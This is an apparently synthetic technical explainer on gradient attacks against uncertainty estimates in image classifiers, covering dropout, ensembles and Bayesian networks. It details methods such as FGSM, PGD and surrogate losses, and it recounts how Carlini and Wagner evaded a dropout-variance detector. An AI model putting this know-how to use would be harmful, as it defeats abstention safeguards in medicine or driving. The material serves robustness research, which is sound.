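# Gradient-based attacks on uncertainty estimators that cannot be differentiated directly

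## What a gradient attack on an uncertainty estimate has to compute

Many machine-learning classifiers output a label and a number for how uncertain that label is. The model and the number together make up an uncertainty estimator. People who deploy classifiers in medicine, lending or driving want this number so they can hand doubtful cases to a human. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input that alters the model's output. Most research on these attacks targets the label, and a smaller body of work targets the uncertainty. In both cases, the attacker usually finds the change by following a gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the output with respect to every number in the input. Some estimators make that gradient hard to get, for several different reasons.

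An image classifier might answer only when its top probability is at least 0.9 and otherwise pass the image to a person. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) judge estimators by such a rule, with a general threshold $\tau$ in place of 0.9. For example, they train a network on handwritten digits and show it pictures of letters, nearly all of which a good estimator should reject. The attacker wants to alter a rejected letter, too slightly for a human to notice, so that the network classifies it as a digit.

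### The number under attack

The probabilities that decide the matter are the model's predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities it finally reports after any averaging over its own uncertainty. An ordinary network has one set of weights and nothing to average. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, and each set of weights drawn from it is a posterior sample. If $p(y \mid x, w_s)$ stands for the probabilities that the $s$-th sample gives for image $x$, the model reports

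$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s).$$

Monte Carlo sampling approximates an average by drawing random samples and taking their mean. A deep ensemble does much the same with a few separately trained networks.

Several summaries of these probabilities can serve as the uncertainty. The simplest is one minus the top probability. Entropy, $H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y)$, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes share it equally. The variance of each class's probability across samples, summed over classes, measures how much the samples disagree. When the model predicts a number instead of a label, the uncertainty is usually the variance of its outputs.

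Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, use a standard identity that splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x,w)]\big)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y \mid x,w))\big]}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Expected data uncertainty is the doubt that remains inside each sample taken alone. Mutual information is the doubt that comes from the samples contradicting one another. Three small cases with two classes and two posterior samples show how the measures come apart (entropies use the natural logarithm):

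| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average | Total entropy | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.32 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who minimises variance could move an image from the top row to the middle row, where the variance is zero but the classifier still abstains because the top probability is still 0.5. Only the bottom row passes the 0.9 rule. With more than two classes, entropy can also rise when the top probability rises. For example, going from (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) raises the entropy from 0.69 to 1.23. So the attacker has to know which number determines whether the classifier abstains before computing a gradient.

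The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Feng and colleagues use "aleatoric" only for the expected data uncertainty. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, use it for the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty in the split above.

### Two goals and one optimisation problem

An attack on a label succeeds when the label comes out wrong. Uncertainty has no such ground truth for any single image. Ledda and colleagues therefore define success statistically: high uncertainty ought to go with a high chance of error, and the attacker tries to break that link. They write the attack on a reported uncertainty $U$ as

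$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \gamma\, U(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p < \epsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius, the largest change the attacker may make. Most of this work uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which $\epsilon$ limits the change to any single pixel value.

With $\gamma = 1$ the attacker lowers the uncertainty, which is an overconfidence attack. One example is the letter that passes for a digit. Ledda and colleagues describe another, in which police trust a crowd-counting system's undercount in bad weather because the reported interval is narrow. With $\gamma = -1$ the attacker raises the uncertainty, which is an underconfidence attack. This doesn't cause users to accept wrong predictions, but a doctor has to recheck scans that the system had handled correctly, and eventually stops using it. Ledda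 and colleagues describe both attacks but tested only the overconfidence attack.

Unless stated otherwise, the attacker has white-box access. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, but knows only the distribution of the randomness used at prediction time. This matters for random estimators because the attacker can draw any number of samples but cannot know which ones the defender will draw. An altered image that scores 0.91 on the attacker's draws may score 0.88 on the defender's, so a fair test uses fresh draws.

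### From a gradient to an altered image

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Measuring how the uncertainty responds to a small change in each one would take that many runs of the model. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the network and computes all the derivatives in one extra pass. This is why attackers care so much about having a gradient.

The cheapest way to use it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They replace the loss $J$ by its linear approximation around $x$ and ask which change within the radius raises it most. For a linear function and a cap on each pixel, every pixel should move by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own derivative:

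$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the label. To lower an uncertainty $U$, put $U$ in place of $J$ and subtract.

The linear approximation also explains why tiny changes can be enough. The predicted total change is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which grows with the number of pixels. If the derivatives averaged 0.001 in size, a change of 0.005 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) would shift the output by about 0.75 in the image above. Even when Goodfellow and colleagues attacked only the label, confidence did not reveal the errors. On digits, at $\epsilon = 0.25$, a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) got 89.4% of the altered images wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%.

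Networks are only roughly linear, so a single big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step for raising a loss $L$; with the gradient taken at the current image it reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

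The step size is $\alpha$, the set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed region. For an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\epsilon$, the projection clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. FGSM is the special case of a single step with $\alpha = \epsilon$.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the best $\delta$, because the problem is not concave. To see how much this matters in practice, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from $10^5$ random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different images but with similar loss values, which they took as evidence that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for the loss they tested, the cross-entropy of ordinary classifiers, but it does not carry over to an objective whose gradient is mostly noise or exactly zero.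 On such an objective, PGD can move aimlessly or not at all even when there are harmful images well within the allowed distance, a condition known as gradient masking.

### The ordinary case: ACE

Attacking uncertainty is easy when nothing blocks the gradient. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed this in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* with an attack called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). ACE computes the sign of the gradient of the model's confidence in the label it currently predicts. It then moves the image one step of size $\epsilon$ towards lower confidence if that label is correct, or towards higher confidence if it is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, ACE halves $\epsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times, and returns the original image if every attempt fails. Accuracy therefore does not change, but the attacker needs to know the true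 label or have a good guess at it.

Galil and El-Yaniv measure the harm with the error rate among images whose confidence is above a threshold, averaged over all possible thresholds. For ResNet50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs, a white-box attack with $\epsilon = 0.005$ raised this average from 0.070 to 0.555, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. A model with that accuracy that was more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one would score about 0.58, so one signed step brought the ranking close to the worst possible.

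Even when an uncertainty estimate can be differentiated, attacking it directly isn't always most effective. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested ACE on Monte Carlo dropout, where the model makes several passes with random units switched off and reports the entropy of the average. ACE could target either that entropy or the top probability from a single pass without dropout. In their supplement, they report that on the small network MobileNetV2, with 30 passes and $\epsilon = 0.005$, targeting the entropy brought the averaged error rate to 0.588, while targeting the top probability brought it to 0.623. At the smallest radius they tried, 0.00005, targeting the entropy was marginally more effective.

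### Four obstacles that share a name

To explain why they had to rework their attack for some models, Zeng and colleagues call the argmax, Monte Carlo sampling and other parts of Gaussian process prediction "non-differentiable". The word covers at least four situations, and a remedy that works for one can return a gradient that looks plausible but is wrong for another.

Two of the four concern randomness. An estimator that samples approximates an expectation, $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z;\,x)}[f(x,z)]$, where $z$ is whatever the program draws at random. The image $x$ can enter through the function $f$, the distribution $p$, or both. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, built their treatment of random programs on this distinction. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, call parameters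 of the function "structural" and parameters of the distribution "distributional". Both papers focus mostly on training, whereas in an attack the image takes the place of the parameters.

#### Draws that ignore the image

Dropout masks and posterior samples look like an obstacle and hardly are one. The program draws them from the same distribution whatever image comes in. The derivative can then move inside the expectation,

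$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_z[f(x,z)] = \mathbb{E}_z[\nabla_x f(x,z)],$$

and the remedy is to differentiate with each draw held constant and average over many draws. Athalye and colleagues use this identity against defences that randomise the input or the network. What the attacker pays is noise. With $S$ independent draws the error of the average shrinks like $1/\sqrt{S}$, and since FGSM and PGD keep only the sign of each derivative, the noise does its damage at pixels whose true derivative is small compared with that error.

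#### Draws that depend on the image

A Gaussian process output layer gives each class score a mean and a variance, both of which change with the image. If the program draws a score from that distribution and treats the draw as a constant, the computed gradient omits the score's dependence on the image, which the attacker needs. For example, let $u$ be a draw from a normal distribution with mean $x$ and variance 1. The average of $u^2$ is $x^2+1$, and its derivative at $x=1$ is 2. If the program treats the drawn $u$ as a constant, it computes a derivative of 0, however many samples it takes.

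The remedy is either to rewrite the draw as a differentiable function of the image and of noise that does not depend on the image (the reparametrisation trick), or to use the score-function estimator, $\mathbb{E}[f(u)\,\nabla_x \log p(u;x)]$. In the example, the rewritten draw is $u = x + \eta$, where $\eta$ is standard normal noise. Both methods give 2 on average, but a single sample has variance 4 with the rewritten draw and 30 with the score function, so the score function needs more than seven times as many samples for the same precision. Schulman and colleagues note that its variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, though subtracting a constant baseline from $f$ can reduce it.

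It is general because it needs no derivative of $f$ and also works for discrete draws. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) again names high variance as its weakness and tries to extend the lower-variance method to discrete draws. When both $f$ and $p$ depend on the image, the gradient has two terms, and an attacker who computes only one gets a biased direction without any warning from the software.

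#### Steps, argmax and counts

The next obstacle is a zero gradient, which can occur even without randomness. Suppose a small change to the image moves the reported probabilities from (0.62, 0.30, 0.08) to (0.63, 0.29, 0.08). The top probability rises by 0.01, but the index of the top class stays the same and the test against 0.9 still returns "refuse". The top probability is a maximum of smooth functions, so its gradient is that of the top class's probability, except at exact ties, which an attacker almost never encounters. The index and the test are constant almost everywhere and then jump, so their gradient is zero at nearly every image and undefined at the rest, which gives PGD no direction to move in.

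For the 0.9 rule, the attacker can simply ignore the test and increase the top probability. More generally, an attacker can replace a step function, an argmax or a count with a surrogate loss, a differentiable function to optimise instead. Athalye and colleagues use a variant that keeps the original function on the forward pass and uses a smooth approximation only to compute derivatives. They found that using the approximation on both passes worked far worse, or not at all, against some defences.

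Drawing more samples does not help estimate the gradient when each sample passes through a step function. Suppose each draw adds standard normal noise to a score $m(x)$ and counts as a "yes" vote when the result is positive. The expected share of "yes" votes is a smooth function of $m$ with slope 0.4 at $m=0$, but each vote has derivative zero, so the average of the derivatives is also zero. Schulman and colleagues state that moving the derivative inside the expectation requires the function being averaged to vary continuously with the input. Networks built from piecewise linear units meet this condition because they have kinks but no jumps, whereas each vote jumps from 0 to 1. The score-function estimator can still recover the slope if one treats the noisy score as a draw from a normal distribution with mean $m(x)$. The same uncertainty estimator can therefore fall under a different heading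 depending on how it is written.

The surrogate's gradient must also point in a direction that changes the uncertainty estimate as the attacker intends. Variance is differentiable, but an attack that optimizes it could get stuck in the case shown in the middle row of the table above.

#### Code that cuts the gradient

The last obstacle is in the code. Automatic differentiation relies on a record of the operations that produced the output, but prediction code often stops keeping that record to save memory, or converts values to a format the record does not cover. The model's output still varies smoothly with the image, but the software returns an error, a zero, or the derivative of only the part it recorded. This incomplete derivative is the worst outcome because it can be mistaken for the full gradient.

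An attacker can solve this by computing the same quantity with code that keeps the record. Zeng and colleagues did something close to this for SNGP, a classifier with a Gaussian process output layer, by following its training implementation, which has to be differentiable for training to work. Training and prediction code do not always compute the same number, so an attacker should run both on the same image and compare the outputs before trusting the gradient.

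## Dropout networks and deep ensembles: variance or cross-entropy as the objective

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles estimate uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same image. Both can be differentiated, but attackers who minimised the reported variance directly did worse than those who minimised a surrogate loss.

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random set of units at each step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off before they use the network. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed, leaves it on and draws a new random mask, the list of units that stay on, for every pass. Each mask gives an approximate posterior sample. Engineers can also add dropout to a network trained without it. The networks in a deep ensemble share an architecture but differ without masks because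 they start training from different random weights.

Since the masks do not depend on the image, the attacker can differentiate each pass with its mask held fixed. Let $f_s(x)$ be the class probabilities from pass $s$, $\bar f(x)$ their mean over $S$ passes, and $J_s(x)$ the matrix of derivatives of $f_s$ with respect to the image. The variance summed over classes, and its gradient, are

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\lVert f_s(x)\rVert^2 - \lVert \bar f(x)\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla V(x) = \frac{2}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} J_s(x)^{\top}\big(f_s(x)-\bar f(x)\big).$$

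Each pass contributes to the gradient in proportion to its distance from the mean, so the gradient shrinks as the passes come to agree. With random masks, $V$ is on average $(S-1)/S$ times the true variance. That factor is the same for every image, so the gradient is correct on average up to that factor, and the attacker only has to deal with noise. An ensemble has no such noise because its members are fixed, and the attacker differentiates the same networks that the defender will use.

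### A detector built on dropout variance

The first attacks on dropout variance were meant to evade a detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed using the variance to catch images altered to change the predicted label. They reasoned that such images lie away from the training data, where the masked networks should disagree. To test this, they attacked networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 and counted how often the variance over 50 passes rose. FGSM raised the variance for 92.2% of handwritten digits from MNIST and 74.7% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

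Feinman and colleagues also tried two versions of the basic iterative method, an earlier relative of PGD. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, the variance rose for 83.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. When it continued well past that point, the variance rose for only 4.0%. The longer attack had no uncertainty term in its objective, but it pushed the images so far into the wrong class that the masked networks' predictions agreed again. A detector that relied on variance alone would have rated most of these images as no more suspicious than the originals. Feinman and colleagues combined variance with an estimate of how close an image's internal features lie to those of the training data, and this second signal still exposed the images.

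Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the variance on its own, with 30 passes and an alarm threshold of 0.02. On MNIST it caught 96% of the images from two weak attacks, with fewer than 1% false alarms. (Ledda and colleagues later gave this figure for CIFAR-10, but the original is for MNIST.) Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack of their own, which has no fixed perturbation radius. It looks for the smallest change that moves the image $x$ to a chosen wrong class $t$ by minimising

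$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z$ stands for the logits, the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, and $\kappa$ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed all others. The constant $c$ balances the attack's success against the size of the change to the image. The attack's objective did not include the detector, which still caught 75% of the attack images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

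Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the detector by adding an extra class to the classifier for images the detector flags. The score of that class, $(1+V(x)-\tau)\max_i Z(x)_i$, exceeds all the others whenever the variance is above the threshold $\tau$, so an image classified as the target class also passes the detector. The attack mostly failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They attributed the failure to the objective. The variance is computed from probabilities, whose rate of change varies by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of $c$ worked for the whole search.

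They then removed the variance from the objective. They drew $K$ masks, computed $\ell$ separately for each masked network, and minimised the sum. If every masked network classifies the input as $t$, their outputs agree and the variance is small even without a variance term in the objective. This version succeeded against the defence 98% of the time. The detector, the attacker's knowledge and the optimiser were the same in both attempts, so anyone who had stopped after the first would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness.

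Dropout did force the attacker to change the images more. On MNIST, the average change in Euclidean distance grew from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold, to 1.1, and remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner explain that the altered image has to work for dropout masks the attacker has never seen, which is nearly as hard as fooling a separately trained network. On MNIST, 90% of their altered images also fooled a network trained on different data. They considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten they examined that they had not completely broken.

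### Three objectives

In 2017 the attacker wanted a wrong label and had to keep the variance low to get away with it. Ledda and colleagues consider an attacker who wants low uncertainty whatever the label is. They compare three objectives, each within a perturbation radius of $\epsilon$. The minimum-variance attack goes after the reported number itself:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \log V(x+\delta).$$

The other two attacks minimise a cross-entropy,

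$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log \bar f_c(x+\delta),$$

and differ only in the class $c$. The auto-target attack chooses the likeliest wrong class. The stabilising attack chooses the class that the model already ranks first, so the label can stay as it is. Ledda and colleagues credit the auto-target idea to Carlini and Wagner, although the 2017 attack summed a loss over the passes where this one takes the logarithm of their mean, a difference that the next section examines. Zeng and colleagues had used the stabilising loss in 2022, against ensembles among other models, to disguise out-of-domain images.

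The main experiment used ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10. Some were trained with dropout at rates of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, some had it added after training, and others formed ensembles of five. Every attack used 150 PGD steps of size 0.002, with radii from 1/255 to 8/255. Against dropout, the attacker averaged over 30 passes at each step, or 4,500 forward and backward passes per image. The evaluation used 100 passes.

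The stabilising attack lowered both the variance and the entropy more than either alternative, whether or not the networks were trained with dropout. Accuracy did not fall under the stabilising or the minimum-variance attack. At 8/255, the variance fell to around $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout and around $10^{-6}$ for ensembles, although both started at similar levels. Networks given dropout only after training started with a higher variance, which was harder to reduce to zero.

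Ledda and colleagues were surprised that ensembles did worst, since ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than dropout. They suggest that more members would help. The gap likely arises because an attack on an ensemble has to work on only five networks, all known to the attacker, whereas the defender of a dropout network can draw new masks after the attack from a very large number of possible ones. If so, a bigger ensemble would narrow the gap, but the attacker would still face no randomness.

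They also tested whether the attacks could prevent the models from detecting unfamiliar images. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes were not in the training data, and had each model reject the images with the highest estimated uncertainty. Without an attack, the models mostly rejected the unfamiliar images first. As the attack radius grew, they did so less reliably, and eventually they rejected familiar images first. The minimum-variance attack was again weaker than the stabilising attack against networks trained with dropout.

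Ledda and colleagues also attacked DUQ, a classifier that makes a single pass and uses the distance to the nearest class centre as its uncertainty. The attack did not fully succeed on unfamiliar images, even at large radii, and they suggest that DUQ may keep such images far from any centre. This result needs more caution because they report only 10 steps of size 0.001 for the attack. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255, so without a random starting point the attack could not have used the larger radii. DUQ may appear resistant only because the attack ended too early.

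### Why the surrogate beat the direct objective

Suppose a two-class model gives the top class probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in three passes. An attacker can remove the variance by making all three passes output 0.7, or can push the mean towards 1.

| Top-class probability in three passes | Mean | Variance, summed over classes | Entropy of the mean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.053 | 0.61 |
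| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00013 | 0.06 |

Low variance does not guarantee a high mean probability for the top class. If the passes average 0.7 for that class, making them all output 0.7 removes the variance but leaves the entropy unchanged. Pushing the mean to 1 removes both, because the mean can reach 1 only if every pass outputs 1. More generally, if the mean probability of the top class is $m$, the variance summed over classes is at most $1-m^2$. Raising $m$ to 0.99 therefore guarantees a variance below 0.02 for any number of classes.

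This accounts for the difference in entropy, but the stabilising attack also reached lower variance than the attack that minimised variance directly. Both attacks search the same set of allowed images, so there were lower-variance images that the direct attack failed to find.

Ledda and colleagues say that the surrogate draws all the passes towards the same stable prediction. This may work so well because of how a network turns logits into probabilities. With two classes, a small change in the difference between the logits changes the top probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is 0.21 at $p=0.7$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. If the masked networks' logits disagree by the same small amount at both values of $p$, the variance of their probabilities is roughly 450 times smaller at 0.99. There, the attacker doesn't have to make the logits agree, and the low variance is more likely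 to persist under a new set of masks. At 0.7, the attacker has to remove the disagreement between the logits, using a noisy gradient that shrinks as the attack succeeds.

That shrinking gradient would seem to be a good reason to minimise the logarithm of the variance. The variance is a squared quantity, so when it falls from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ its gradient typically shrinks about a hundredfold. The logarithm divides the gradient by the variance,

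$$\nabla \log V = \frac{\nabla V}{V},$$

and the result grows instead. But the PGD steps that Ledda and colleagues took depend only on signs, which dividing by a positive number leaves unchanged, so for a single image the logarithm makes no difference to the step unless rounding errors interfere. They report only that it performed better. It could matter for an attack that uses the size of the gradient, or for one that adds up the logarithms of several variances, such as one per pixel, because that changes how much weight each of them gets.

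### When the attack has to change the label

The auto-target attack has more difficulty reaching low uncertainty because it must first move the image into another class. With two classes, an image that starts with probability 0.9 for its original class has an entropy of 0.33. As the attack lowers that probability, the entropy rises to its maximum of 0.69 at 0.5 and returns to 0.33 only at 0.1. The variance also tends to rise, since small differences in the logits affect the probabilities most near 0.5 and the masked networks may even favour different classes.

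An attacker with a small radius may reach the perturbation limit near the peak. The two iterative attacks that Feinman and colleagues tested also differed in this respect, since one stopped at the boundary while the other continued. With a large radius, the auto-target attack matches the stabilising attack, though at 8/255 it was still less effective on networks that received dropout after training.

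Attack software usually keeps the first misclassified image, or ranks any misclassified image above a correctly classified one. That rule tends to save images from the part of the path where uncertainty is high. Ledda and colleagues reran the auto-target attack, keeping the image with the lowest uncertainty so far, and uncertainty then fell steadily as the radius grew. An evaluation using the usual rule could therefore report that an attack raised uncertainty even though the same run had produced images with lower uncertainty.

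### Object edges in segmentation

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of a photograph its own class, and so its own uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues attacked a segmentation network with dropout added after training, using PASCAL VOC photographs, a radius of 2/255 and 20 passes per step. The minimum-variance attack generally lowered the variance but did poorly along the edges of objects. They think this is because the network has to switch abruptly between classes there. Pixels on the two sides of an edge have nearly the same surroundings, so it is hard to make every pass switch classes at exactly the same place.

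Their surrogate gets rid of the edge. It gives every pixel in the image the same target class $c$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\log f(x+\delta)_{\omega,c},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of pixels. They choose the class that already covers the most pixels, usually the background, because this leaves the fewest pixels to change. In their examples, both the variance and the entropy dropped across the whole image. Pushing pixels towards a wrong class did not lower the uncertainty nearly as much.

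The evidence is two example images, with no averages over the dataset. The attack also makes the predicted objects disappear from the map, whereas the stabilising attack preserves them. A doctor looking at a scan would see a confident prediction that nothing is there. That could be more dangerous than a confident outline in the wrong place, but it is easier to notice if the doctor can see the tumour.

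### Adversarial training as a defence

The same group later looked for a defence. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, asked whether adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images to protect its labels, also protects its uncertainty. Their theory covers two classes and unlimited data. If the true probability of class A for an image is $z$, ordinary training leads the network to report $z$. Against an attacker who can shift the reported probability by up to $\beta$, adversarial training leads it to report

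$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1),$$

which is closer to one half. With $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the network reports 0.74, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. They argue that an overconfidence attack then has further to go. An underconfidence attack also becomes harder, because the entropy is highest at the boundary between the classes and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach.

The first half of this argument is weaker than the second. An engineer can raise the entropy of any classifier's predictions by dividing its logits by a constant greater than one. With two classes, this doesn't change how the images rank by uncertainty, so an attacker could alter the ranking just as easily as before. A higher starting entropy helps a user with a fixed threshold, but it doesn't by itself help the estimator distinguish doubtful images from clear ones.

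The experiments used 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection, and attacked 8,000 images per dataset, both to raise and to lower the uncertainty. The attacks that raised it minimised the cross-entropy towards equal probabilities for all classes. The reported gap is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the attacks reached for each image. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, the average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 for 14 of the 15 models, where the largest possible entropy is 2.30. On ImageNet, with a radius of 4/255, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 out of a possible 6.91.

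The remaining CIFAR-10 model had the smallest gap, 0.15, and Ledda and colleagues marked it as unreliable. Its architecture is known to mask gradients, so their attack may have failed without the model being robust. The next smallest gap, 0.34, was for a network that ranked 13th of 15 at keeping its labels under attack. That network was also very underconfident, with an average confidence on unaltered images about 0.39 below its accuracy of 0.86. Under the 0.9 rule from the previous section, it would reject roughly half of those images or more.

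A better test of usefulness is whether the entropy still separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher entropy than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack changed only the unfamiliar images, which came from ten CIFAR-100 classes. At 8/255, the AUROC of five of the six CIFAR-10 models fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. The sixth model's fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which means it usually gave unfamiliar images lower entropy than familiar ones. Adversarial training preserved some of the separation in most of these models, but not in all of them.

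All 23 classifiers were adversarially trained, so these results don't measure how much adversarial training improves on ordinary training. The journal version, published online in 2025, adds one such comparison for segmentation. At 8/255, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues found an average gap of 2.64 for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks also have different architectures, so the training may not explain all of the difference.

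These results do not yet cover Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles. Public collections contain hardly any adversarially trained Bayesian models, so the study uses only classifiers that make a single forward pass, which gives no variance between predictions. Ledda and colleagues leave tests of dropout and ensembles to future work and caution that their attacks were not exhaustive.

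## Bayesian neural networks: the loss of the average and the average of the losses

Monte Carlo dropout draws posterior samples with little compute, but the samples are rather crude. Researchers who want better ones use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or variational inference. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle moving through the space of weights and records its positions as samples. These follow the exact posterior if the simulation runs long enough, but the method is too slow for large networks. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior by maximising the variational bound (ELBO), so the quality of its samples depends on how closely that distribution matches the posterior.

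In 2020, researchers argued that averaging over such samples protects a network against gradient attacks without any added defence. If they were right, the protection might extend to the uncertainty estimate, since entropy and top probability are computed from the same average.

### A proof that the gradients cancel

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) starts from the geometry of the data. Images of digits occupy a thin surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible images. A large network trained to completion on unlimited data has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so moving an image along it does not change the loss. To raise the loss, an attacker has to move the image off the surface, in directions in which the training images never vary.

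The data say nothing about how the loss should slope in those directions. For any network whose loss slopes upwards there, Carbone and colleagues construct another that fits the data equally well and slopes downwards. If the prior favours neither, both get the same posterior weight and their slopes cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big]=0,$$

where $D$ is the training data. The result needs unlimited data, a fully trained network with enough parameters to fit any smooth function, a prior that is flat or very wide, and an average over the exact posterior. It holds at almost every point of the data manifold, but not away from it.

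There is a gap between finding one mirror-image network and showing that the whole posterior cancels. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture and prove a version of it. They use the fact that a Bayesian network with independent normal priors turns into a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. The mean prediction of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum over the training images $x_i$. For a kernel that depends on dot products, the mean and its slope in a direction $v$ are

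$$\mu(x)=\sum_i a_i\, g(x^\top x_i), \qquad v^\top\nabla\mu(x)=\sum_i a_i\, g'(x^\top x_i)\; v^\top x_i .$$

If all the data lie in a linear subspace and $v$ is perpendicular to it, every $v^\top x_i$ is zero, so the slope is zero too. This proof holds for any amount of data, but it requires infinite width and a flat data manifold. The manifold of digit images is surely curved. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved manifolds, because nearby training points often dominate the prediction.

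They also tested the effect on data along a straight line in the plane, where they knew the manifold exactly. With 512 hidden units, networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an average slope across the line of 0.013 to 0.048, depending on the assumed noise, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size. The slope along the line stayed above 1 for all of them. So the cancellation occurs in small networks, but it is incomplete.

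### Attacks that did less harm than noise

Carbone and colleagues then attacked networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They used 500 images, 250 posterior samples and a radius of 0.1. For comparison, they also raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1 at random. The table gives the percentage of images that the networks still classified correctly.

| Data and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
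|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Random noise did more harm than the gradient attack in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions were the two attacks on the MNIST network with variational inference. Carbone and colleagues took this as support for the theorem.

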